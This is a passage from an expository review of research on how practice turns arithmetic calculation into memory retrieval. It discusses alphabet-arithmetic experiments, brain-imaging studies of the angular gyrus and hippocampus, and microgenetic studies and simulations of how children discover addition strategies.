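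The average included the +5 equations, which people had come to answer faster than the +4 ones. Suppose a person takes 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.1 seconds to add 2, 3, 4 and 5. A straight line fitted to all four times rises by only 50 milliseconds per letter, while one fitted to the first three rises by 200. If she had memorised the +5 equations and was still counting the rest, the first line would not show that. Thevenot and colleagues estimate from Logan and Klapp's graph that, without +5, each extra letter still added about 125 milliseconds, the same time it takes to recite a letter.

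They then trained 19 people for 25 sessions, about twice as long as Logan and Klapp had. They also trained another 21 for 12 sessions on numbers up to 6, to see whether the drop would move to the new largest number. It did, since by the end of training these people were faster at +6 than at +5. The table gives the extra time per letter for true equations:

| Experiment | Session | All equations | Without the largest number |
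|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers 2 to 5 | 1 | 472 ms | 536 ms |
| Numbers 2 to 5 | 12 | 163 ms | 286 ms |
| Numbers 2 to 5 | 25 | 108 ms | 217 ms |
| Numbers 2 to 6 | 1 | 441 ms | 487 ms |
| Numbers 2 to 6 | 12 | 163 ms | 236 ms |

Some of the drop for the largest number came from equations at the end of the set, such as J + 5 = O, which people can recognise easily because few other equations contain O. Without these equations, the drop in the first experiment was smaller but still there, so Thevenot and colleagues agree with Logan and Klapp that people probably memorised the hardest equations on purpose. Not everyone did this, since in the first experiment six people showed a lasting drop, six never showed one, and seven went back and forth. For the six who never showed one, each extra letter still added 265 milliseconds after 25 sessions.

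These results make it hard to claim that everyone ends up remembering every answer. In places, Thevenot and colleagues go further and conclude that practice speeds up calculation and does not replace it. The averages can't establish that because, as with children's sums, they could come from a mix of strategies. Someone who counts at 500 milliseconds per letter on 40% of trials and remembers the other answers will average 200 milliseconds per letter. Thevenot and colleagues acknowledge that people may mix the two strategies, but they did not ask participants which one they used on each trial.

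The same dispute extends to ordinary addition. Six-year-olds take about 400 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number, and adults only about 20. Groen and Parkman suggested in 1972 that adults remember 95% of the answers and count for the rest, which would give .05 × 400 = 20 milliseconds. Retrieval theorists, such as Chen and Campbell, now also explain the increase by how memory works. People meet small sums more often, and large sums share their answers with more other sums, which causes interference. On this view, the increase doesn't mean that adults are counting.

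Thevenot and colleagues suggest that adults may still count very small numbers, but so quickly that they don't notice. They cite research in which adults solved additions faster if they saw the plus sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers, while seeing the multiplication sign early did not help with multiplication. They infer that the plus sign prepares a procedure. Other studies estimate that an automatic count takes about 45 milliseconds per step. In Thevenot and colleagues' own experiments, each extra letter added much more time than this on average, so they suppose that automatic counting takes years to develop. That would make it hard to test in a laboratory, which is one reason to look at brain activity as well as solution times.

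Retrieval theorists can also cite people's poor performance on the half of the alphabet they had not practised. This is good evidence that practice did not improve counting in general, but weaker evidence that people had stopped counting, because they may have become faster only at the steps they practised, such as going from E to F.

A 1999 experiment by Zbrodoff also supports retrieval. Someone who checks A + 5 = E by counting "B, C, D, E" can stop at E, because she has reached the proposed answer after only four letters. If the equation is A + 5 = G, she has to count at least as far as F. She should therefore reject answers that fall short faster than answers that go too far, but only while she is counting. On the first day, people rejected answers that fell short 401 milliseconds faster on average. By the thirteenth day the difference had disappeared, and Zbrodoff concluded that they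 had switched to memory.

Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Automatization through Practice*, showed that response times on the first day don't fit this explanation. People rejected answers two letters short faster than they accepted true ones, but they took longer to reject answers one letter short than to accept true ones. If they had been stopping their count early, they should have been faster in both cases. They may have rejected the answers two letters short without counting, by noticing that, say, C is too close to A to be the answer to A + 4.

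Averaging also partly explains the disappearance on the thirteenth day. People still rejected short answers faster when adding 3 but more slowly when adding 5, so the differences cancelled out. Dewi and colleagues found no evidence of early stopping in their own training experiment with 19 adults. We therefore can't use Zbrodoff's test to determine when people stop counting, but this limitation doesn't show that they continue.

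Practice may strengthen memory for the answers and speed up counting at the same time. Both happen in *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026), where a simulated learner chooses between counting through the letters and remembering the answer according to how long she expects each to take. Suppose remembering takes her 1 second and counting takes 400 milliseconds per letter. She should count for +2, which takes 0.8 seconds, and remember the answer for +5, because counting would take 2 seconds. If practice cut counting to 180 milliseconds per letter, she could count +5 in 0.9 seconds and should go back to counting, unless remembering had also become faster.

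The model reproduced the finding that adults memorise larger problems earlier than smaller ones. It also reproduced the results of an experiment in which some people practised with neighbouring letters, such as A, B and C, and others with every second letter, such as A, C and E. Problems with neighbouring letters share more counting steps. For example, A + 3, B + 3 and C + 3 all include the step from C to D, so people who skipped B practised that step less. Those who practised with every second letter relied more on memory, as we would expect if their counting had improved less.

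In these simulations, the learner still used both counting and retrieval at the end of training, depending on the problem. This fits the evidence better than the view that one of them takes over completely. But people may not compare expected times at all. A race between counting and retrieval would also lead them to remember the answers that take longest to count, as would a decision to memorise whatever seems hardest.

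### When a child trusts her memory

Children face a further difficulty, because the answer they remember may be wrong. In 1984, Siegler and Shrager proposed a model of how children deal with this. A child first tries to remember the answer. If her memory of it is strong enough to pass a confidence threshold, she gives that answer. Otherwise she calculates, for example by counting on her fingers.

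The model links each problem to several possible answers, including wrong ones. In one of Siegler's examples, the link between 2 + 1 and 3 has a strength of .80 out of a total of 1.00, so a child who tries to remember the answer retrieves 3 on 80% of attempts. For 3 + 5, her links may be spread over 6, 7, 8 and 9, none of them very strong. If her threshold is .50, no answer will reach it, and she will count. She can therefore use memory for 2 + 1 and her fingers for 3 + 5, knowing only how strongly she remembers each answer.

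Whenever a learner states an answer, she strengthens its link to the problem, even if the answer is wrong. Suppose she solves 3 + 5 by counting twenty times, and each answer adds .05 to its link. She gets eight 14 times, but skips a number and gets nine the other 6 times. The link to eight is now .70 and the link to nine is .30. If she always said the first answer that came to mind, she would say "nine" 30% of the time and strengthen the link to nine each time. With a threshold of .50 for link strength, she rejects nine and either tries to remember again or counts.

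Instance theory has a similar problem. The same child would have 14 traces with the answer eight and 6 with the answer nine. If all are equally fast, a wrong one will come back first 30% of the time. Logan supposes that people ignore memories that contradict each other and go back to calculating, but the race doesn't explain how they notice the contradiction.

Children's mistakes suggest that they remember wrong answers they have calculated. Children often work out 8 × 4 by adding fours. They may add one four too many or too few and get 36 or 28, or add wrongly and get 33. According to Siegler, children make the same kinds of mistakes when they answer from memory, and so do adults under time pressure.

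Children usually still come to remember the right answer, because a child who calculates reasonably well gets it more often than any particular wrong one. Siegler's simulation of multiplication got 8 × 9 wrong on 8 of its first 10 attempts, but by the end of learning it answered 72 on 99% of trials. Its mistakes had been spread over several answers, while its correct calculations all strengthened 72. A child who always made the same mistake would instead come to remember the wrong answer confidently, and would need someone to tell her that it was wrong.

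So outcome feedback can strongly affect which answer a person remembers, even if she doesn't need it to start remembering. At the end of each session, the participants in Thevenot and colleagues' first experiment saw only the percentage they had got right, so they couldn't tell from it which equations they had got wrong. They still halved their average time over the 25 sessions and became slightly more accurate. The best performers could win a bonus of 50 Swiss francs, which gave participants a reason to try hard, but nothing rewarded them for remembering instead of counting. According to instance theory, people need only pay attention to equations that always have the same answers to start remembering them.

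Deciding to memorise answers can speed up the change, as the people who memorised the +5 equations showed. Keeping track of how well each strategy works can also speed it up. Siegler's later version of the model adds a record of how fast and accurate each strategy has been, both on each problem and overall, and the simulated child uses strategies with better records more often. The child then comes to use retrieval more, both because the answers become easier to remember and because remembering them is fast and accurate.

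Under SSL, every correct answer a child gets by counting makes her more likely to count again. In Siegler's model, it also helps her remember the answer, so the more accurately she counts, the sooner she can stop counting. Siegler reports that children who calculate more accurately do retrieve correct answers more often, in subtraction as well as addition. This may be partly because children who are good at arithmetic are good at both calculating and remembering answers, but if success only strengthened the strategy that produced it, we would expect the opposite correlation.

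## What changes in the brain as arithmetic becomes retrieval

If adults can count too fast to notice, neither their solution times nor their reports will show whether they counted or remembered an answer. Brain activity could help if counting and remembering depend on different parts of the brain. Most of the relevant studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of activity in each region. A single reading is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers compare conditions, such as practised and unpractised problems.

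The four regions researchers have mostly looked at include the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which helps people hold numbers in mind and keep track of the steps of a calculation. Another is the intraparietal sulcus, a groove toward the top and back of the brain, which responds to quantities. Activity there typically increases when people count or break a problem into easier parts, according to the review *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities*. A third region, the hippocampus, deep inside the brain, helps people form and recall memories.

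Researchers have long linked arithmetic facts to the angular gyrus, which lies below the intraparietal sulcus in the parietal cortex. Klein, Moeller and Willmes (2013) explain why in *A neural disconnection hypothesis on impaired numerical processing*. In the most influential model of number processing, people remember facts such as 2 × 3 = 6 in verbal form, using language areas on the left side of the brain and the angular gyrus. If the model is right, a person who switches from calculating to remembering should show less prefrontal and intraparietal activity and more activity in the angular gyrus.

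### Training adults on hard multiplication

Researchers train adults on problems beyond the times tables, such as 43 × 9. In a 2003 study by Delazer and colleagues, 13 adults practised 18 such problems for about an hour a day over five days. They then solved trained and untrained problems of similar difficulty in a brain scanner. The left intraparietal sulcus was more active for the untrained problems, and the left angular gyrus was more active for the trained ones. The researchers took this as a sign that people had moved from calculation to retrieval.

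Ischebeck and colleagues found the same pattern in 2006. In a later experiment, reported in *Flexible transfer of knowledge in mental arithmetic*, people practised only ten multiplication problems the day before the scan. Untrained problems again activated several frontal and parietal areas, so the difference doesn't seem to require a week of practice.

People had also seen the trained problems many times, so the difference might reflect familiarity rather than retrieval. Delazer and colleagues partly addressed this in 2005 by training people for a week on two invented operations. IBE-UNESCO's *How does the brain learn simple arithmetic?* gives 9 § 15 and 4 # 17 as examples. People learned one operation as a series of steps that produced the answer, and the other by drilling the answer for each pair of numbers. The angular gyrus was more active for the drilled problems. Because people had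 practised both operations, practice alone doesn't explain the difference, though the drilled problems may still have been easier by the end.

Researchers can also check the interpretation by asking people what they did. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes an experiment in which 28 adults did mental arithmetic in a scanner. The angular gyrus was most active for problems whose answers they reported remembering, while a wider network of frontal and parietal areas was active for problems they reported calculating. But people tend to remember the answers to easy problems, so this comparison doesn't separate retrieval from ease either.

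### More activity, or less of a drop?

"More active" can be misleading here, because the angular gyrus is usually less active during arithmetic than at rest. If its signal falls by 0.3% when a person solves an untrained problem and by 0.1% when she solves a trained one, a brain map comparing the two would show the 0.2% difference as activation for the trained problem, even though both problems reduced the signal. Bloechle, Huber and colleagues, in *Fact Learning in Complex Arithmetic* (2016), point out that most of the training studies found this kind of difference.

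These earlier studies had compared trained and untrained problems only after training, so the researchers scanned 32 adults before and after five days of practice on 34 problems, such as 36 × 8. Participants saw each problem 30 times in all. In the scanner, they chose between the right answer and one that was off by 10. Between the two scans, they became about 1.3 seconds faster on the trained problems and half a second faster on problems they had never practised.

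After training, the angular gyrus signal dropped less for trained problems than for untrained ones, as in the earlier studies. But the signal for the trained problems was no different from what it had been before training. Bloechle and colleagues calculated that the data were 3.7 times as likely if there was no change as if there was one, which is only a little above the usual cutoff for "substantial" evidence. If people had switched from calculating these answers to retrieving them from memory, and retrieval relied on the angular gyrus, its activity should have increased.

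Some researchers think that activity in the angular gyrus reflects a task's difficulty. The region belongs to a network whose activity drops when people concentrate on a task, and drops further when the task is hard. *Arithmetic in the signing brain*, which compared deaf signers with hearing people who don't sign, found a larger drop for difficult multiplication than for simple multiplication, but no such effect of difficulty for subtraction. The before-and-after result also counts against this explanation, because training made the problems much easier without changing the signal. Bloechle and colleagues cite another experiment in which a harder numerical task produced a smaller drop.

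Bloechle and colleagues suggest that the angular gyrus helps shift attention when an answer comes to mind. After training, participants had to switch between problems whose answers they remembered and problems they had to work out. Before training, every problem required both memory and calculation. To work out 36 × 8, for example, a person might remember that 30 × 8 is 240 and 6 × 8 is 48, then add them. This idea would explain the results, and it fits an earlier finding that drill increased angular gyrus activity in a task with shapes, where people had no arithmetic facts to remember. But Bloechle and colleagues had predicted more angular gyrus activity in both comparisons and came up with the explanation afterwards.

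Bloechle and colleagues argue that the hippocampus and neighbouring areas play a central role in retrieving arithmetic facts. I think their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Part of the left hippocampus was more active for the trained problems after training than before, but another part was less active. When they averaged the signal over the whole hippocampus, they found no change. The same test also showed no change in the angular gyrus, and they treated that as evidence against its role in retrieval.

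Participants may also have chosen the right answer without retrieving it. After typing 288 thirty times, someone could pick it over 298 because it looked familiar, even if she couldn't recall what 36 × 8 was. Bloechle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule this out. They note that participants had to produce the answers during training, but the scanner recorded their brain activity while they chose between answers.

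### Children who rely more on memory

Adults in these studies learn a few dozen answers in a week, while children learn theirs over years. Rivera and colleagues reported in 2005 that activity during arithmetic shifts with age from frontal to parietal areas. *Individual Differences in Math Ability Determine Neurocognitive Processing of Arithmetic Complexity* describes the usual interpretation, that older children rely more on specialised number processing and on facts they can retrieve automatically. But children of different ages also differ in schooling and brain development, so comparing them can't show that a change of strategy caused the shift.

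Qin, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *Hippocampal-neocortical functional reorganization underlies children's cognitive development*, scanned 28 children aged 7 to 9, then scanned them again about 1.2 years later. They also scanned 20 adolescents aged 14 to 17 and 20 adults aged 19 to 22, once each. In the scanner, participants judged whether sums such as 5 + 9 = 14 were correct. Outside it, they solved 18 additions and said how they had done each one, while an experimenter watched for signs of counting. If a child moved her fingers but said she had remembered the answer, the researchers recorded counting.

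By the second visit, the children remembered more answers and counted less. The average increase in retrieval was a little under half the standard deviation of the children's individual changes, so quite a few children probably changed little or retrieved less. Hippocampal activity increased in 23 of the 28 children, while activity in several prefrontal and parietal areas fell. We would expect both changes if the children were calculating less and remembering more.

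However, the children whose hippocampal activity increased most were not the ones who came to use retrieval most. A better predictor was connectivity, or how closely activity in the hippocampus rose and fell with activity in other regions during addition. Changes in its connectivity with a region of the right prefrontal cortex predicted changes in retrieval with a correlation of .71. The correlations were .53 for the corresponding region on the left and .51 for the left intraparietal sulcus. These are probably too high, because Qin and colleagues chose the regions by their relation to retrieval in the same 28 children. They tested the predictions on children left out of each calculation, but data from those children had already been used to choose the regions.

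Qin and colleagues cite an experiment in which connectivity between the hippocampus and the cortex predicted how much children aged 7 to 9 gained from eight weeks of mathematics tutoring. *Neurocognitive modeling of latent memory processes reveals reorganization of hippocampal-cortical circuits* cites evidence that hippocampal connectivity predicts gains in children's arithmetic better than intraparietal sulcus connectivity does.

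Adolescents and adults remembered more answers than the children, yet their hippocampus was less active than the children's at the second scan and about as active as the children's at the first. Qin and colleagues explain this with a common theory of memory, in which the hippocampus is needed to learn a fact but the cortex gradually takes over. They also found that the pattern of hippocampal activity varied less from one problem to the next in adolescents and adults than in children. They interpret this as a sign of more stable memories, but because they compared patterns from different problems, it could also mean that adults approach every sum in much the same way.

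If the cortex takes over, adults who lose much of the hippocampus should still know their times tables. Alzheimer's disease usually damages the hippocampus early, and *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a 2026 review, reports that people with the disease often but not always have trouble with arithmetic facts. In one study it covers, patients were worse at remembering answers but still fairly good at choosing strategies to suit the problem. In other studies, some patients still knew their multiplication facts. These results are compatible with the theory, but they can't isolate the effect of hippocampal damage because the disease also damages other regions.

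### How reliable is the shift?

Even the direction of the changes in children varies between studies. *The neural correlates of mental arithmetic in adolescents* contrasts Qin and colleagues' results with those of Rosenberg-Lee and colleagues, who compared different children within the same age range and found that frontal and parietal activity increased over a school year.

In *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* (August 2026), Artemenko and Avcil tried to replicate the shift from frontal to parietal areas in children, young adults and older adults, but found no such shift. The study was a registered report, so they committed to their hypotheses and analyses in advance and couldn't choose whichever comparison happened to work. People could still have gone from calculating to remembering, but researchers can't safely infer that from a supposed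 shift between frontal and parietal areas.

Training experiments with children haven't settled the matter. In *Reduction but no shift in brain activation after arithmetic learning in children*, children practised multiplication for two weeks. Afterwards, brain activity during the trained complex problems fell but didn't shift from one region to another. The angular gyrus became more active for complex problems the children had not practised, the opposite of what the retrieval account would suggest. In another experiment, children trained on problems such as 16 × 4 showed neither the expected change in the hippocampus nor greater angular gyrus activity for the trained problems.

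Children with mathematical disabilities showed another pattern in *Training causes activation increase in temporo-parietal and parietal regions*. After two weeks of training, activity in the area around the angular gyrus increased for the simple problems they had practised and decreased for those they had not. The children also reported using retrieval more. They may have been at an earlier stage of learning than the other children, or the results may differ because the signal differences measured in all these studies are small.

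The other possibility is that practice makes children faster at calculating, as Thevenot and colleagues argue for adults. Suárez-Pellicioni, Berteletti and Booth (2020), in *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains*, scanned 46 children at age 11 and again two years later. They used a rhyming task to locate regions that process words and a task about quantities to locate regions that process numbers. Children who engaged parietal cortex more for subtraction at 11 later made larger gains in fluency. This result fits faster calculation better than verbal retrieval, at least for subtraction, which schools drill less than multiplication. But parietal activity at 11 doesn't show how the children were solving the problems at 13.

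### From a region to a strategy

All these interpretations require the researcher to infer a strategy from activity in a region that does several things. Suppose the angular gyrus signal is high on 80% of the trials on which a person remembers the answer and on 50% of those on which she calculates. If she uses each strategy half the time, a high signal raises the probability that she remembered the answer only from .50 to

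(.50 × .80) / (.50 × .80 + .50 × .50) ≈ .62.

These percentages are invented, but they show why an average difference between strategies may do little to identify the strategy used on a given trial. Qin and colleagues' results raise a related problem, because adults and the youngest children had similar hippocampal activity but used different mixtures of strategies.

Researchers can do better by using the pattern of activity across many brain regions and the order in which patterns occur. In 2016, Tenison, Fincham and Anderson combined fMRI with hidden Markov models, the method used to infer people's strategies in the spider game. The hidden state is what the person is doing, and the evidence includes the pattern of activity in their brain.

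The researchers divided each trial into reading the problem, solving it and responding. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* describes the model they used to predict how these stages change with practice. At first a person works out the answer by arithmetic. Later she retrieves it from memory, which shortens the solving stage. Eventually she recognises the problem and presses the right keys automatically.

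These changes are hard to tell apart using only total solution times. Suppose a person used to spend 1 second on each of three stages and now solves the problem in 2 seconds. She may have halved the time she needs to retrieve the answer and become half a second faster at pressing the keys, or she may have stopped retrieving the answer as a separate step. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by estimating how long each stage took.

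Tenison and colleagues concluded that people pass abruptly from one phase of learning to the next, and at different times for different problems. Averaging over the problems would hide these abrupt changes. Suppose a person practises ten problems, each of which takes her 6 seconds to calculate or 2 seconds to answer from memory. She switches to memory on the fifth encounter with one problem, the sixth with another, and so on until the fourteenth with the last. Her average time falls by 0.4 seconds per encounter, from 6 seconds to 2. A researcher who saw only the average would think she had improved steadily, although her time on each problem fell all at once.

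A hidden Markov model assumes that there are separate phases, so on its own it will divide even a gradual change into phases. Researchers therefore have to compare models to determine the number of phases. UC Irvine's *Phases of Learning* (2017), a summary of Tenison's research, describes a study that compared models with different learning curves and numbers of phases, fitted to individual problems. Tenison and colleagues also allow people to get faster within a phase, so their account includes gradual improvement as well as jumps.

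fMRI is also slow compared with thinking, because blood oxygen takes several seconds to respond. That makes it hard to time a retrieval that takes less than a second. Tenison and Anderson (2016), in *From computation to automization*, turned to magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from one millisecond to the next. They found that practice changed even the brain's initial response to a familiar problem. This suggests that people begin to treat a practised problem differently very early on, before they could have done much calculation.

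### What the scans show about feedback

We can learn little about feedback from these studies because most of them never vary it. Bloechle and colleagues gave participants feedback after every attempt during training and left each problem on the screen until they entered the right answer, which should have made it harder to memorise a mistake. But everyone got this feedback, so we can't tell how much of the change in the brain came from it and how much from solving the same problems thirty times.

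Children in the long-term studies had presumably received plenty of feedback from teachers, but the researchers didn't compare those who had received more with those who had received less. Bloechle and colleagues also found differences in parts of the reward-sensitive striatum, but practice with the problems could explain these just as well as feedback could.

The best comparison of teaching methods here is Delazer and colleagues' experiment with invented operations, which varied the instruction by teaching people either the steps or the answers. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers could tell one group whether each answer was right and give another only a percentage score at the end of the session, as Thevenot and colleagues did, and scan both groups before and after training. If both groups changed in the same way, repetition would be enough to explain the change. The scans would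 still only show how people come to rely on a strategy they already have, since every adult in these experiments had been remembering multiplication facts since primary school.

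## How children discover new strategies

To find out where a new strategy comes from, researchers need learners who don't have it yet, and they have mostly studied young children learning arithmetic. Testing a child only in September and June may show that she has started to add by counting up from the larger number, but it won't show what she was doing when she first thought of it.

Researchers use microgenetic studies, in which they observe learners trial by trial while their strategies are changing. Siegler and Crowley, in *The Microgenetic Method*, require the researcher to observe each child throughout the change, observe her often relative to how fast she is changing, and analyse every trial closely enough to infer what produced the change. These studies take a lot of time, but they can reveal strategies that a child uses only briefly before adopting a better one.

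Siegler summed up the findings of such studies as overlapping waves, meaning that a child uses several strategies at each age and gradually changes how often she uses each one, rather than replacing one with the next. To take invented figures, at five she might count everything for 70% of her sums, count on for 10% and remember the answer for 20%. At six the shares might be 30%, 40% and 30%, and at seven 5%, 25% and 70%. Even at six, when she counts on most often, she uses the other two strategies for 60% of her sums.

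*Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) assessed 98 children once a week for eight weeks as they learned single-digit multiplication, and found in a statistical test that overlapping waves described their strategies well. Children also often return to older ways of thinking for a while after discovering more effective ones, according to Siegler's summary of about 50 microgenetic studies, reported in Science News' *Learning in Waves*.

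Strategy selection learning theory (SSL) can explain such shifts in frequency, but not how a strategy enters the repertoire.

### Counting on from the larger number

Siegler and Jenkins (1989) observed children discovering a new strategy. Jones and VanLehn describe the study in detail in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (1991). Eight children, aged four and five, solved about 15 sums a week for 11 weeks. After each sum, an experimenter asked the child how she had got her answer, told her whether it was right, and gave her a gold star if it was. The researchers used videotapes to check what she had actually done.

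The children's school taught the sum strategy, in which a child counts out each number on her fingers and then counts all the fingers again. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody taught the children any other strategy during the study. All eight came up with the shortcut sum, in which a child counts straight through both numbers once. Seven also began to use the min strategy, counting on from the larger number. The table shows how much counting each strategy requires.

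| Strategy | What the child counts for 2 + 5 | Counts for 2 + 5 | Counts for 2 + 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 to 2, 1 to 5, then 1 to 7 | 14 | 50 |
| Shortcut sum | 1 to 7 | 7 | 25 |
| Counting on from the first number | 3 to 7 | 5 | 23 |
| Min | 6 to 7 | 2 | 2 |

Jones and VanLehn list the sums on which children first used the min strategy as 2 + 5, 4 + 1, 3 + 1, 1 + 24, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3. Most of these are easy, and some children had already solved the same sum in another way. The children took longer than usual on the sum where they discovered the strategy and on the sums just before it. Their error rates suggest that they weren't finding these sums particularly difficult, so they may have been slow because they were working out something new rather than because they were stuck.

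In the eighth week, the researchers began including sums such as 2 + 23, hoping that children who couldn't count that far on their fingers would have to invent the min strategy. Jones and VanLehn say that no child first used the strategy on one of these hard sums, but this is hard to reconcile with their own list, which includes 1 + 24. Even if one child did discover the strategy on a hard sum, the others on the list discovered it on easy ones.

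The hard sums had a much clearer effect on children who had already discovered the min strategy. These children began to use it far more, both on the hard sums and on the ordinary ones that followed. This may be because one hard sum demonstrates the strategy's value much better than an ordinary one. As the table shows, the min strategy saves 5 counts over the shortcut sum on 2 + 5, and 23 counts on 2 + 23. No comparison group went without hard sums, so some of the increase might have come from practice. But Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, describe the change as abrupt, which fits an effect of the hard sums better than gradual improvement from practice.

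A child can therefore discover a strategy and then barely use it. How often children used the min strategy also depended on whether they knew they had found it. Some could explain it the first time they used it, and one called it a "smart answer". Others denied using it even when the videotape showed them doing so. The more aware children later used it on about 60% of the trials on which they counted, and the less aware children on fewer than 10%.

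Awareness may help a new strategy spread, but with so few children, the more aware ones may just have been better at arithmetic. A later experiment by Crowley and Siegler gives some support to the idea that understanding matters. They found that explanations helped children keep using a new strategy when older strategies might have interfered, apparently by giving them a new way to organise the new strategy's goals. Children benefited equally from their own explanations and the experimenter's.

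### A shortcut children used before they could describe it

If some children don't know what they have discovered, asking them will miss the moment of discovery. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes an experiment, published by Siegler and Stern in 1998, that used solution times to find that moment. Children were given problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 to 18 and then subtract 5. She can also add 5 on her fingers and then put all the fingers down at once, which Siegler and Stern called negation. Or she can use the shortcut of noticing that the fives cancel and saying "eighteen".

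Siegler and Stern tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first session. The children came once a week for eight weeks, and the researchers classified each answer by how long it took, what the child visibly did and what she said afterwards. If she answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said she hadn't calculated, they concluded that she had used the shortcut. If she answered just as fast with no sign of calculating but said she had added and subtracted, they inferred that she had used it unconsciously.

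Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. Their average time fell suddenly, from 12 seconds on the three trials before the first unconscious use to less than 3 seconds on that trial. Children who practised only problems of this kind used the shortcut unconsciously on 80% of the three trials just before their first conscious use, compared with 9% of trials in the experiment as a whole. The 80% is high even allowing for the fact that the 9% includes the many later trials on which children used the shortcut and said so, which partly explains why it is so low.

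The label "unconscious" depends on believing the solution times over the child's report. She might have known that she hadn't calculated, but said she had because schools expect children to work things out. In that case, her willingness to admit it changed a few trials later. She didn't lack the words, since she soon described the shortcut. Either way, the times show that she used the shortcut before she reported it, so a researcher relying on reports alone would have dated the discovery too late.

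After children first reported the shortcut, they kept using it for the remaining trials that the researchers tracked in that session. When the next session began a week later, most had gone back to calculating. Fewer than 35% used the shortcut on any of the first four trials, but more than 90% were using it again by the end of the session.

In four of the experiment's sessions, one group solved 20 problems like 18 + 5 − 5, while the other solved 10 of these and 10 like 18 + 5 − 3, where the shortcut doesn't work. Children in the unmixed group discovered the shortcut earlier, used it more and took fewer trials to go from unconscious to conscious use. Siegler and Stern had predicted this from the idea that a strategy becomes conscious as its activation builds up. However, the unmixed group also solved 80 problems that allowed the shortcut in those sessions, compared with 40 in the mixed group.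 The researchers compared the groups only on the first 10 such problems in each session, which doesn't control for the extra practice from earlier weeks.

The unmixed group discovered the shortcut early but overused it in the last session, which contained new kinds of problems. These children used it more often than the mixed group did, both on problems like 18 − 5 + 5, where it works, and on problems like 18 + 5 + 5, where it doesn't. A child who has seen only problems where the last two numbers cancel can succeed by saying the first number whenever the other two match, so she has no reason to check the signs. Mixing in problems like 18 + 5 − 3 would teach her to check that the numbers match, but she would need problems like 18 + 5 + 5 to learn to check the signs.

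### Inventing strategies from old ones

The Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation (SCADS), which Shrager and Siegler published in 1998, is a computer simulation of how children choose and discover ways of adding. It extends Siegler's earlier model, in which a child chooses strategies based on records of their speed and accuracy but can't invent new ones. The records also cover groups of problems that share a feature.

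At first, the sum strategy takes all the simulated child's attention. As she practises, the steps become automatic, which frees some attention for reviewing what she has just done. Suppose she has solved 2 + 5 by counting two fingers, then five fingers, then all seven. She has counted every finger twice, and one of the rules in SCADS is to delete steps that repeat work, so she can count straight through to seven instead. Under another rule, if a strategy works better when she carries out its steps in a particular order, such as starting with the larger number, she creates a version that always uses that order.

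Some of the procedures she creates this way are wrong. For example, she might propose counting the first number twice, which would give 4 for 2 + 5. Before trying a new procedure, she checks that it represents both numbers and includes both in the total. Counting the first number twice leaves out the 5, so she rejects it. Shrager and Siegler called this check a goal sketch filter. If a procedure passes, she can use it, and it competes with her other strategies on speed and accuracy.

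In SCADS, success with an old strategy can help a child replace it, so she can discover a new one without first getting an answer wrong. Each correct answer from the sum strategy makes her more likely to use it again, as in SSL, but repeating it also frees the attention she needs to improve on it.

Siegler justifies the filter by pointing out that the children in the 1989 study invented several correct ways of adding but no incorrect ones. In another experiment, children who had not yet discovered the min strategy watched someone use it and rated it better than an incorrect strategy. But as Hansen and colleagues object, SCADS doesn't explain how children learn what a valid addition procedure must contain before they have mastered addition.

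Hansen and colleagues built a simulation without a filter. It learns from rewards, and sooner rewards count for more. It starts with the sum strategy and a slight tendency to keep counting, because children have practised counting long before they add. After counting "one, two" for the first number in 2 + 3, the simulated child occasionally continues with "three, four, five" instead of starting again at one. If she stops at five because it seems right, she has found the shortcut sum strategy by accident. Later she may recall that two means two fingers and no longer count them out, which takes her toward the min strategy.

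This simulated child got 13.4% of sums wrong, close to the 15% in Siegler and Jenkins's study, and she didn't make mistakes such as counting one number twice. Her habits led her to useful experiments, so she didn't need to reject useless ones. But Hansen and colleagues simulated only sums up to 5, where a child might well recognise the answer when she reaches it. She seems less likely to recognise 25 while counting through 2 + 23. On 13% of trials, the simulated child recalled the larger number and then used the rest of the sum strategy, which nobody had reported in children. Hansen and colleagues suggest that observers may have recorded this as the ordinary sum strategy.

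Jones and VanLehn's program, GIPS, also has no filter and relies on feedback to weed out bad procedures. It sometimes tries a step before all the usual conditions are met. If the step still works, the program drops the unnecessary condition. For example, it learns that it can stop counting out the first number before it has raised any fingers, so it starts counting on from that number. Jones and VanLehn compare the feedback GIPS gets to telling children whether each answer was right. However, a person tells GIPS whether each attempted step succeeded, which is process feedback, while the children's gold stars depended only on the final answer. GIPS therefore has a much easier credit assignment problem than the children did.

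In *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, Giles, Perfors and Mollica offer a more recent rival account, based on the fact that children learn the sum strategy from a teacher. They propose that a child first tries to reconstruct what her teacher did and later looks for the fastest way to the right answer, preferring simple procedures throughout. Their model went from the sum strategy to the shortcut sum, then to counting on from the first number and finally to the min strategy. When the model had no teaching phase, it skipped the sum strategy and started by counting on from the first number.

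The third stage of that sequence is a problem. In Siegler and Jenkins's study, only one child ever counted on from the first number, and she did so on six trials, all after she had discovered the min strategy. Giles and colleagues also object that if children edit their own strategies, it is unclear why they would need practice to do so. According to SCADS, they need practice because it frees their attention. Giles and colleagues' other objection, that there is little evidence of children examining their own strategies, is harder to answer, especially when some children deny using the strategy they have just invented.

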